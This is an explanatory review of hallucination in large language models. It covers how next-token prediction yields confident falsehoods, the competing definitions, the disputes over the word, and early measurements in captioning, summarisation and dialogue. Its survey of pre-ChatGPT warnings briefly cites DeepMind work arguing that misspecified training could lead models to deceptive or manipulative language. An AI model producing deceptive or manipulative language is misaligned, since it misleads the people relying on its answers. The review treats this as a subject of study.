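# Hallucination in large language models: early warnings, causes and measurement

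## What hallucination means and how language models produce text

A hallucination in a large language model is a plausible, confidently stated output that has no basis in fact or in the text that a user supplied. A large language model is a program that takes text as input and produces words that could follow it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude gave the name of a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and nothing in their wording indicated this.

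Researchers agree that answers like these are a problem, but not on which other outputs should be called hallucinations. Some want to stop using the term altogether.

### How a model writes

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it uses all the tokens so far to compute the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. It picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give 0.90 to "Canberra" and 0.06 to "Sydney", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens (the figures are invented). *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) explains that chatbots can choose at random among the most likely tokens, because this comes closer to the variety of human writing. If the choice follows the probabilities, the model writes "Sydney" about six times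 in a hundred, and the next sentence then builds on that answer.

The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it, and none represents whether the sentence is true. Developers can add a web search or a second pass that checks the draft, but the model produces correct and false sentences by the same basic procedure.

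The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run a very large body of text through the network, which assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each position. The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The penalty at each position is −log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with the natural logarithm, which is about 0.7 if the real next token had a probability of one half and about 4.6 if it had a probability of one in a hundred. This stage produces the base model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false. Training favors true statements only to the extent that they are more common in the text or fit its patterns better. Large models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns, but they can't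 work out a stranger's birthday from patterns.

A base model is awkward to talk to because a likely continuation of a question may be another question. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses example answers, people's ratings of the model's answers, or rewards for correct results. Pantsar and Fabry list the aims of this stage for ChatGPT as good language, factual accuracy and the avoidance of harmful output. Developers therefore do try to make the model accurate at this stage, even though next-token prediction alone does not aim at truth.

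Post-training can also make a model more likely to abstain, which means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know" or asking for more context. A model that abstained on every question would never hallucinate, but it would not be useful. For questions with a single right answer, OpenAI sorts responses into accurate responses, errors and abstentions.

Calibration is how closely confidence matches the rate of success. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she announces a 70% chance of rain, on about 20% of the days for which she announces 20%, and so on. Calibration is different from accuracy. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet. For a language model, confidence may be a probability inside the program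 or a figure that the model writes out ("I am 80% sure"), and the two can differ.

A well-calibrated model can still make false statements. Suppose a model has no information about someone's date of birth beyond the fact that people have one. If it is calibrated, it spreads the probability over the calendar, about 1/365 for each day. A forecaster could publish all of these probabilities, but a chatbot that answers has to write one date, and the reader sees "10 September" with no sign that the other dates were about equally likely. Kalai and colleagues point to evidence that pretraining produces a weak kind of calibration, in which the probability a model gives to a set of texts matches how often such texts occur in the data. They add that an assistant that no longer hallucinates should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

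### Three definitions

OpenAI uses the shortest definition, which is that hallucinations are "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Under this definition, a statement is a hallucination if it contradicts the facts about the world and a reader could believe it.

Another tradition defines hallucination by whether a statement has support. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes hallucination as unfaithful information that is "not fully grounded or verifiable". In its strict form, the grounding definition covers any statement that neither the training data nor the prompt supports, whether or not it is true. The survey is less strict because it also refers to a mismatch with observable facts, which makes truth relevant.

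The faithfulness definition is older and comes from tasks such as summarisation and translation, where there is always a source text to compare the output with. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content" and calls this the most inclusive and standard definition. The output is therefore judged against the source text, which may itself be wrong.

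When a model works from a source text, researchers distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source cannot confirm. For example, if an article reports that a hospital opened in 1998, a summary that gives the year as 1989 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If the article doesn't mention beds, a summary that adds "the hospital has 400 beds" contains an extrinsic hallucination, even if the hospital does have 400 beds. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes an earlier taxonomy that uses "intrinsic" for causes that lie in the model and "extrinsic" for causes that lie in the knowledge it draws on.

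*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces these disagreements to three choices that authors often leave unstated: the reference world, meaning whatever the output is supposed to match; what the model has in view as input; and the conflict policy, a rule for which source takes precedence when two disagree. The falsehood definition takes the actual world as its reference, the grounding definition takes the training text and the prompt, and the faithfulness definition takes one document. The paper advises specifying all three choices before claiming to have found a hallucination.

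### Where the definitions disagree

Five cases show the differences. A model invents a wrong birthday for a private person. It counts two r's in "strawberry", which has three. It repeats the popular belief that people use only a tenth of their brains. It names as prime minister someone who has since left office. It guesses a birthday without evidence and happens to be right.

| Case | Plausible falsehood | No grounding in training data or prompt | Unfaithful to a supplied source |
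|---|---|---|---|
| Invented birthday | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the source omits the date or gives another |
| Miscounted letter | Yes | Yes, the prompt contains the word | Yes, if the word itself counts as the source |
| Popular misconception | Yes | No, many texts repeat it | No, if the source repeats it too |
| Outdated fact | Yes, on the day of the question | No, it was right in older texts | Yes, if the source names the successor |
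| Lucky guess | No | Yes | Yes, if the source omits the date |

The invented birthday is the easier case, which is probably why it is used so often as an example. The misconception is harder because the model has done what pretraining rewards, continuing text as people do, and still produced a false statement. Teaching the model to abstain when it lacks information would not help, because it has plenty of information here, even if some of it is false. The problem gets worse when a user asks for a summary of an article that contains the brain myth. A faithful summary repeats the falsehood, but silently correcting it makes the summary unfaithful to the article. No system can satisfy both definitions in this case, so someone has to decide how it should handle the conflict.

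A statement can become outdated and false without any change in the model. For example, an election can turn an answer that was correct when training ended into a plausible falsehood. Whether the model "hallucinated" then depends on the date of the question, which is odd if hallucination is a defect of the model. The grounding definition avoids this problem, but it doesn't count the outdated answer as a hallucination, even though the answer may be of no use to the person who asked.

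The lucky guess matters most for measurement. A model that guesses a birthday blindly has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and it would produce the right answer by the same process as the 364 wrong ones. The falsehood definition counts only the wrong answers as hallucinations, so a test that compares answers with a key gives credit for luck. The grounding definition describes the process better and would also count the lucky guess, but outsiders can hardly apply it. They would have to search the training data, which the developers of most commercial models do not publish, and then decide how much support is enough.

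The miscounted letter can qualify as a hallucination under all three definitions, but many people would hesitate to call it one because it looks like a slip in a calculation. The error arises partly because the program receives "strawberry" as a few tokens, not as ten letters. Kalai and colleagues include counting errors and invented facts in the same general analysis, but they attribute counting errors to a poor representation of the problem and invented facts to the absence of any pattern to learn.

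Researchers also disagree about whether a hallucination must be confident. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, so "I don't know" is never one. By its count, only 35% of text-based hallucination papers at five large machine-learning and language conferences from 2021 to 2025 define the term that way. The paper also re-evaluates 14 hallucination methods on two models and finds that they mostly measure expressed uncertainty, giving higher hallucination scores to admissions of ignorance than to confident errors. If that holds up on more models, some published progress against "hallucination" concerns something other than confident errors.

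All of these definitions sort outputs into two categories. In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, Reiter (2025) argues that this is too simple for real use. He gives the example of a program that summarises a consultation between a doctor and a patient. If the summary falsely says that the patient was vomiting, it could lead to the wrong care, but the same error about the patient's wife probably would not. Both errors count equally as hallucinations. A summary can also mislead by leaving something out, even if everything in it is supported. In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024), Kees van Deemter examined how researchers classify both hallucinations and omissions in programs that turn data into text. He proposed a synthesis based on logic, but still found limitations in all the current approaches.

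Kalai and colleagues avoid what they call the "definitional tangles" by working with an abstract set of errors. They divide all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and their mathematics applies wherever someone draws the line. This is sensible for a proof, but anyone who wants to count hallucinations in practice has to decide where to draw it.

### Errors, lies, confabulation and bullshit

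Not every error is a hallucination. A model that omits a closing bracket in code has made an error, but the output makes no claim about the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* distinguishes errors, which concern outputs, from hallucinations, which concern the world that the outputs presuppose. For example, citing a nonexistent court case presupposes a world in which the case exists.

According to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whom Pantsar and Fabry quote at length, a liar must have a view of what is true and try to lead someone else away from it. A model that has no information about a person's birthday and invents one is not lying in this sense, because it has no truth to conceal.

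Some writers prefer "confabulation", the psychologists' word for filling a gap in memory with a false story without intending to deceive. The journalist Benj Edwards proposed it in 2023, while granting that it was also imperfect. Pantsar and Fabry reply that psychologists and philosophers use the word in several senses, and that the sense Edwards chose involves seeming to remember an event from one's own life, which chatbots do not have. That seems a little severe, since Edwards claimed only that the two fill gaps in a similar way. A better objection is that the word suggests a special process that starts when information runs out, whereas the model predicts the next token in the same way when the answer is right.

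Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) proposed the term "bullshit", in Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt's bullshitter, unlike a liar, does not care whether what he says is true, and Frankfurt identifies bullshit by this "indifference to how things really are". Hicks, Humphries and Slater call bullshit hard if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about what he is doing, and soft otherwise. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because its output looks like claims about the world but nothing behind that output is concerned with truth. They argue more tentatively that it also produces hard bullshit, because its designers built it to pass for a speaker with beliefs and people can usefully describe it as if it intended to mislead them about what it is doing.

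Pantsar and Fabry reject both the soft and hard versions of the claim that ChatGPT produces bullshit. Even soft bullshit, as defined, presupposes a speaker with an agenda, and they hold that ChatGPT has none. They say the case for hard bullshit confuses having intentions with having them ascribed by others, and the program with its designers.

The argument about agendas is hard to settle, but two other points seem more important. First, "indifferent to truth" describes pretraining fairly well, since pretraining rewards predicting the next token whether or not the sentence is true, but it describes a finished assistant less well, because developers have selected for correct answers. Second, Hicks and his co-authors' view implies that correct answers are also bullshit, since they come from the same process. That view may help a reader decide how far to trust a chatbot, but it doesn't give researchers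 a separate name for wrong answers, which they need in order to count them.

### The dispute over the word

Psychiatrists use "hallucination" for a vivid perception without an external stimulus, and most objections to applying the word to chatbots start from that definition. Pantsar and Fabry raise three. First, experts disagree about what human hallucinations are, so the comparison explains one unclear thing by another. Second, hallucinations are conscious experiences, and there is no evidence that chatbots have any. Third, hallucination is a kind of perception, whereas chatbots are producing language, and cognitive scientists class that as action. Pantsar and Fabry prefer "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong". They also suspect, without giving evidence, that the word "hallucination" suits companies that do not want to admit to a permanent weakness in their products.

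In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender and the computing researcher Nanna Inie list "hallucinating" with "reasoning" and "intelligence" among the words that sellers use to make their systems look human. They argue that such words oversell the product, encourage misplaced trust, and draw attention away from the people who build a system and answer for its output. They borrow the term "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who used it in 1976 to criticize programmers for giving a loop a name like UNDERSTAND, which assumes what they ought to show. Bender and Inie recommend describing what people use a system for, along with its inputs and outputs.

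Bender and Inie also reject "mistakes" and the phrase "make up" facts, so replacing "hallucination" with "fabrication" would not satisfy them. As indirect evidence, they cite research in which people associated "artificial intelligence" with more competence than "decision support systems". This suggests that labels matter, but they cite no test of whether "hallucination" makes people trust a chatbot more. The word could plausibly reduce trust, since it is usually negative in everyday speech.

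Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni criticize "hallucination" and several other terms for carrying a narrow technical meaning and a human-like everyday one at the same time. They call this strategic polysemy in a 2026 conference paper, whose abstract appeared in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026). A speaker can benefit from the associations of the everyday meaning and retreat to the technical one when someone objects.

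One reason to keep the word "hallucination" is the resemblance that led researchers to adopt it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* describes a human hallucination as an unreal perception that feels real, and says hallucinated text is similar because it reads as fluent and well founded and is hard to spot at first glance. This comparison is about how the text seems to a reader, so it does not require the model to perceive anything. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a tool for assessing how reliable a model seems to its users, also keeps the word without equating people with machines. It borrows from psychiatry the practice of measuring a complex phenomenon with standard scales.

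The plainer substitutes also fail in practice, because none of them specifically describes fluent, confident text that is unsupported. "Factually incorrect" leaves out the summary with the 400 beds, where the added detail may be true but is not in the source. It also includes the misspelt name and the dropped minus sign, which hardly anyone has in mind when they worry about invented court cases.

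## Early findings in translation, captioning, summarisation and dialogue

"Hallucination", a term that critics now want to retire, began as the name of a useful technique in computer vision. Eric Mjolsness introduced the term to the field in his 1986 doctoral thesis. In 1999 Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade published an algorithm for face hallucination, which makes a sharp picture of a face from a small, blurred one. The blurred picture lacks the missing detail, so the program has to add plausible facial detail. Users want such additions in a sharpened picture, but not in a translated contract.

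The use of "hallucination" to mean a fault became dominant gradually. Machine translation researchers already used the word this way in the 2000s. An early use for a neural network that writes text is in Karpathy's (2015) blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*. Karpathy trained a network on 96 megabytes of Wikipedia to predict the next character. Its output had headings and properly closed brackets, but also a Yahoo web address that did not exist. "The model just hallucinated it", he wrote. In another sample, the network made up the ID number and the timestamp but closed every formatting tag in the right order. Karpathy seems to have been more amused than worried, and he used the same word for pages of plausible-looking but meaningless algebraic geometry.

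Nobody had asked that network for information. Later studies examined programs that had to describe a specific input, such as a table, a photograph or a news article, so researchers could compare the output with the input.

### Basketball reports and translations

Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, assembled RotoWire, a collection of about 4,900 professionally written reports on basketball games, each with the game's table of statistics. They trained neural networks to write the report from the table. To check the results, they built a program that picks out pairs such as "Miami Heat" and "95" from a report and predicts what kind of statistic connects them, in this case points scored. They could then look up each extracted claim in the table.

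In the human-written reports, 92% of the extracted claims matched the table, compared with 47% for one neural model and 71% for the best one. A much cruder program, which inserted names and numbers into fixed sentences, reached 99%. Errors by the checking program are probably part of the reason the human-written reports scored below 100%. The gaps between systems are therefore more reliable than the absolute figures.

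Researchers usually scored such systems with BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a text shares with a human-written version. The crude program was the most accurate system but had the lowest BLEU score, about 7, against about 14 for the best neural model.

One generated report covered a game between the Utah Jazz and the Houston Rockets in Salt Lake City. It used basketball idiom correctly ("19 percent from deep"), but it said that the Rockets had more rebounds than the Rockets and that they won "in front of their home crowd". Wiseman and colleagues used "hallucinates" only for the home-crowd phrase, which nothing in the table supported, and suggested that it appeared simply because it was likely under the language model. Their checking program looks for names paired with values, so it would probably miss this error.

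They also asked crowd workers to count the facts in each sentence that the table contradicted. The average was 1.48 for the best neural model and 0.70 for the professional writers. The professionals' figure is surprisingly high, and some of it may be due to the raters' own mistakes. *Learning to Select, Track, and Generate for Data-to-Text* (2019) later reported that some games in RotoWire have two similar reports, one in the training data and the other in the validation or test data. If anything, this overlap would make the neural models look better than they were.

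Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used the term "hallucinations" for translations that were "completely untethered from the source material". They described a way to provoke such translations by altering the input, and found that many common variants of the network were susceptible. They also argued that these outputs seriously damage users' trust. Provoked failures are good evidence that a system can fail, but they don't measure how often ordinary users would see such failures. Hallucinations are infrequent in translations of naturally occurring text.

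Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, proposed separate causes for provoked and natural hallucinations. They connected the provoked ones to memorisation, using Vitaly Feldman's theory that a network has to memorise some rare examples to perform well. They traced the natural ones to noise in the training data. Some patterns of noise led to "detached" translations, which are unrelated to the source, and others led to "oscillatory" ones, which repeat the same words. Hallucinations can also increase when developers train one model on another's translations.

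### Objects that are not in the picture

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, measured how often captioning programs mention things that are absent from a photograph. Their measure, CHAIR, covers 80 kinds of object in a large public collection of photographs. It matches words in the caption to these objects, so that "player" counts as a person. An object counts as hallucinated if it appears neither in the photograph's object labels nor in the captions that people wrote for it. CHAIR gives two rates:

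CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with a hallucinated object ÷ all captions

One system captioned a photograph "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". The photograph showed no bench, so one of the three objects mentioned was hallucinated and CHAIRᵢ was 0.33. Another system's caption left out the bench and was correct. The caption with the bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, while the correct one scored 0.54.

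Between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions on the standard test mentioned an absent object, depending on the system. The rate usually rose when the test photographs combined objects in ways the training captions had not, for example from 8.4% to 11.3% for one system. These figures leave out wrong colours, wrong actions and any object outside the list of 80, so the share of captions with some error must have been higher.

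A captioning program might wrongly mention a fork because it misreads the image, or because "fork" often follows "broccoli and a" in captions. To separate these causes, Rohrbach and colleagues trained one model that received only the image and another that received only the preceding words, then compared the captioning errors with each model's predictions. For the fork, the image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the language model's top prediction was "fork". Systems that hallucinated more also tended to make errors that matched the language model's predictions. This correlation covers only a handful of systems, but it is the most direct early evidence that learned word patterns can override the source.

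Some developers had trained their systems to raise the CIDEr score directly. For one of these systems, the score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, while the share of captions mentioning an object absent from the image rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. Rohrbach and colleagues suspected that CIDEr penalised these errors too lightly. Such increases were common, but in another system trained the same way, the share fell from 15.4% to 14.4%.

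Researchers still use CHAIR. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies it to models asked for a detailed description, with a limit of 512 tokens. Long descriptions mention more objects than single sentences and so have more chances to include an absent one, which means their CHAIRₛ scores are not comparable with the 2018 figures.

### News summaries, word by word

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed of the early studies. It used XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles in which the journalist's opening sentence serves as the reference summary. For each of 500 randomly chosen articles, the researchers collected five one-sentence summaries, four from neural systems and one from the journalist. Three trained annotators judged each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs.

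One article reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative primary for the London mayoral election. It names Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. A fifth system, which the researchers later left out of the count because it scored badly on automatic measures, summarised the article as "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin's" attempt to become Labour's candidate in the 2016 election. The annotators worked in two rounds:

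1. They marked every stretch of words that the article did not support, ignoring the quality of the writing and accepting anything a reader could infer. They then labelled each stretch as intrinsic or extrinsic. "Goldwin" and "2016" are both extrinsic, because neither is in the article. "Labour's candidate" fits the definition of intrinsic, since it misrepresents the article, which mentions Labour but not as Goldsmith's party.
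2. They used Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether the whole summary was true. The election did take place in 2016, so that addition is correct. There was no Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin, so the summary fails anyway.

A summary entered the totals only if all three annotators had marked at least one of the same words.

| Who or what wrote the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Hallucinated but true |
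|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that can copy words from the article | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 2.6% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 5.4% |
| Transformer without pretraining | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 4.6% |
| Transformer with pretraining | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 7.8% |
| BBC journalist | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | Not judged |

Maynez and colleagues found that 73.1% of the pretrained system's 500 summaries contained a hallucination and 7.8% were hallucinated but true. About 89% of its hallucinated summaries were therefore erroneous, slightly less than the figure of over 90% that they state. For the other systems the share was between 93% and 97%. These figures may overstate the amount of false detail, because a summary with one wrong name counted as erroneous even if its other additions were correct. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in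 Abstractive Summarization* (2021) addresses this problem by labelling each name or other entity separately in 800 summaries.

The journalists' row suggests one of the causes. BBC opening sentences often contain facts that the rest of the article does not repeat, and 76.9% of these sentences counted as hallucinated. Training rewarded the systems for reproducing them word by word, which taught the systems to add details that were not in the article. Unlike the journalists, who knew the story, the systems could add only details that their training made likely.

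This can't be the whole explanation, because the systems' rate of intrinsic hallucination was more than twice the journalists'. Maynez and colleagues attribute the difference to poor understanding of the document as a whole. They also found that the pretrained system produced the most faithful summaries and the most additions that were true, which they attribute to the large amount of text it had already processed.

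Overlap scores did no better here than in captioning. For the Goldsmith article, a summary in which "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" became mayor had a higher ROUGE-1 score, which measures shared words, than two of the other four. Over the whole sample, the correlation between ROUGE-1 and the annotators' judgments of faithfulness was only 0.20. Entailment, a separate program's estimate of the probability that the summary follows from the article, was a better guide, with a correlation of 0.43. When the researchers used entailment to choose among the four systems' summaries, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single system.

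The high rates depend heavily on the task. Maynez and colleagues reasoned that if systems hallucinate in one-sentence summaries, they will also do so in longer ones, which are harder to write. The annotations in *FEQA* (2020) only partly support this. Two systems trained on XSum made faithfulness errors in more than half of their sentences, which agrees with the earlier result. But systems trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, where summaries mostly reuse the article's wording, were significantly more faithful, and their errors were more often contradictions than additions. The 70-odd per cent is therefore not a general rate for summarisation, let alone for language models.

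### Conversation and the BlenderBot 2 warning

A conversation often has no table or article to check a reply against, so in dialogue research "hallucination" came to mean a false statement about the world. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. Asked about Kyunghyun Cho, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, GPT-3 described him as a former Go champion working at Google and DeepMind and credited him with several prizes. Cho himself marked the false statements.

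This example is much closer to how people use chatbots today than a basketball report is, but one selected answer is not enough to estimate an error rate. Shuster and colleagues ran their experiments on far smaller networks, such as BART with 400 million parameters and T5 with up to 770 million, which they trained for conversations about factual topics. No one could determine from their results or the earlier ones how often a large general-purpose model would answer an open question falsely.

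They attributed hallucination to the model storing knowledge only implicitly in its parameters, so that it may mix up similar people or get one crucial word wrong. To reduce it, they used retrieval. The program turns the conversation into a list of numbers, compares it with similar lists for a large set of documents, and passes the best-matching documents to the network along with the conversation. According to human evaluators, this reduced hallucinated responses by over 60%, though almost two in five remained. A measure of knowledge improved by 70% on familiar topics and by 85% on unfamiliar ones, as one would expect if missing information was part of the problem.

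Facebook (now Meta) built the same approach into a public chatbot. In its announcement, *Blender Bot 2.0* (July 16, 2021), Facebook AI Research warned that GPT-3 and the first BlenderBot "infamously hallucinate knowledge", meaning that they confidently stated incorrect information. Both models still placed the American football player Tom Brady at his former team. Facebook AI Research also acknowledged that a damaging or deceptive hallucination could cause real harm. Engadget used the word in its coverage, *Facebook’s BlenderBot chat AI*, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

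The new version could search the internet, and the company reported that this cut hallucinations from 9.1% to 3.0%, while admitting that "some remain". In the results table on the project page, ParlAI's *BlenderBot 2.0*, these are the percentages that human evaluators rated "factually incorrect". The table does not give the denominator, which is presumably the chatbot's replies. The 3.0% was measured with the program generating internet searches. The figure was 6.0% in another setting, where the same model could search the internet, consult its memory of earlier conversations or do neither.

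## Warnings about large language models before ChatGPT, checked against what followed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about sixteen months after Facebook's warning about BlenderBot 2. By then, developers, critics and safety researchers had published documents that now look like warnings about hallucination. Some only described what anyone with access to the models could already see, but others predicted what would happen next, which is harder and deserves more credit.

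Five questions help to tell them apart:

1. Did the authors describe fluent falsehood that nobody intended, as opposed to people using a model to deceive?
2. Did they give a cause?
3. Did they say what greater scale would do?
4. Did they foresee who would rely on the output?
5. Did they claim anything specific enough to turn out wrong?

### OpenAI on GPT-2 and GPT-3

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), but declined to release the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes the decision to fears that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce spam and abuse.

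In its GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI treated unintended falsehood only as a flaw in quality. It mentioned "world modeling failures", such as passages about fires burning under water, alongside repetitive text and sudden changes of topic. It also found that GPT-2 wrote reasonable samples about half the time on heavily discussed subjects such as Brexit, but could do poorly on technical or esoteric ones. This was an early hint that reliability depends on how often a subject appears in the training text, though OpenAI did not draw that conclusion.

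The model card, a short document on a model's proper uses, was much blunter. In it, Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, quotes OpenAI's statement that models like GPT-2 "do not distinguish fact from fiction", so OpenAI did not support uses "that require the generated text to be true". Anyone who later built a legal or medical product on a bare language model could have read this warning. OpenAI did not say in the quoted passage whether larger models would differ.

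When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, it said that people would be more likely to misuse text generators if the output became more reliable and coherent. This makes sense for propaganda, but unreliable output can harm someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The researchers reported that human evaluators had difficulty telling its news articles from real ones, and they again discussed misinformation mostly as deliberate misuse. They noted that long outputs could contradict themselves and that the model was not necessarily well calibrated on unfamiliar inputs. They also suspected that scaling might eventually run into the limits of next-token prediction. They did not combine these remarks into a warning about invented answers, though a careful reader could have.

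### The critics

The psychologist Gary Marcus has said that he predicted hallucination in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. The claim is partly fair. Marcus argued that the neural networks of the time could not properly represent an individual separately from a kind. If a network stores a person as a bundle of properties, and similar people share most of those properties, a fact about one person will tend to spread to the others. For example, a network trained on the fact that one woman won the lottery may also output that people similar to her won.

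This resembles GPT-3's error in calling Kyunghyun Cho, a machine-learning researcher, a former Go champion. So Marcus had found a plausible mechanism for one kind of false statement. But the networks he discussed did not write fluent prose, and nobody consulted them for information, so he could hardly have warned in the book about confident answers or the people who would trust them. If he meant that such networks could never keep facts about different individuals separate, he overstated the problem, since large models get many facts about well-known people right.

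In August 2020 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis directly warned about GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review. They gave GPT-3 short everyday scenarios to continue. In one, a thirsty person adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 had the person drink it and die. They concluded that GPT-3 learns how words relate to each other but not how the world works, and that making it larger than GPT-2 had improved the prose without fixing this. They had picked examples that failed, which was fair in an argument about whether the model understood anything, but such examples can't be used to estimate an error rate.

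In *Climbing towards NLU*, also from 2020, Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued more generally that a system that learns only from the form of language, that is, the words without the things they refer to, cannot learn meaning. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks.

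The argument supplies a cause, and it implies that more text of the same kind will not help. The bear example is less convincing now, because people have written a great deal about bears and today's chatbots can therefore give sensible advice about them. Bender and Koller could reply that good advice doesn't prove understanding. That may be right, but then the argument is less relevant to how often the output is false.

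In March 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a system that stitches together word sequences according to probability, without reference to meaning. Most of the paper concerns bias, environmental cost and the careless collection of training text, though people now often cite it as the prediction of hallucination. Its best point about false statements is that readers expect fluent text to mean something and supply the meaning themselves, so fluency can hide an error from anyone who cannot check the source. The paper also came closer than any other critic's work to identifying who would be harmed, citing the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

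### Safety researchers in 2021

In *Alignment of Language Agents*, from March 2021, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind argued that misspecification, or training a system on a goal that differs from what its designers want, could accidentally lead to deceptive or manipulative language. Imitating web text is one example of such a goal, since the text contains falsehoods that nobody wants repeated. Their concern was broader than hallucination, and they did not forecast how often a model would produce false statements.

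*Truthful AI*, an October 2021 paper by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, proposed that developers and regulators hold AI systems to a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", which are roughly statements that a system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. The standard doesn't require anyone to establish intent, so it avoids the question of whether a model can lie. Later events can't really confirm or refute the proposal, because it is about what should happen.

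Laura Weidinger and colleagues, also at DeepMind, came closest to describing the situation after ChatGPT. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, from December 2021, they distinguished false information produced without bad intent from malicious use. They named medical and legal advice as settings where false information could do harm, and explained that a likely sentence is not necessarily correct. Unlike most others, they also pointed out that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to depend on it. On this view, whether harm falls as error rates fall depends on how quickly people stop checking.

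### Gao's argument about imitation

AI researcher Leo Gao's short post *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021) gave the most exact account of a cause. Behavior cloning means training a model to give high probability to whatever a human demonstrator did. Next-token prediction on human text is behavior cloning on a very large scale. Gao's argument starts from the fact that the demonstrator and the model know different things.

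Take a demonstrator who writes down a colleague's birthday:

1. She knows the date, so she writes it without hedging. Call her information h and the text she writes x.
2. The model has to predict x without access to h. The best it can do is consider every possible h and weight each one by how probable it seems: P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h).
3. Producing text from this weighted mixture gives the same result as picking one h at random according to P(h), and then writing as a person would who had actually observed it.
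4. A person who had observed the date would state it flatly. So the model states a guessed date flatly.

The model has therefore copied the demonstrator's confidence but lacks her knowledge. As an invented example, suppose demonstrators can answer 900 of 1,000 questions and admit ignorance on the other 100, while the model has the information for only 600. If it imitates them faithfully, it will also answer about 900 questions, at least 300 of them by guessing.

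Gao's complaint doesn't conflict with the evidence that pretraining produces a kind of calibration. That evidence concerns the model's internal probabilities, whereas Gao's complaint is about its behaviour, such as how often it hedges, asks a question or looks something up. When a model learns by imitation, those rates depend on what the demonstrator knew.

Gao thought the worst feature of this failure was that it is silent. Developers can try to put everything relevant in the prompt, but if they forget something, the model will "silently roll the dice and then pretend nothing ever happened". Conversely, a model that knows more than the demonstrator will ask needless questions and then act as if it were ignorant. The argument also applies to differences in ability. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the people it imitates will use a calculator too rarely, because it will use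 one only as often as they do.

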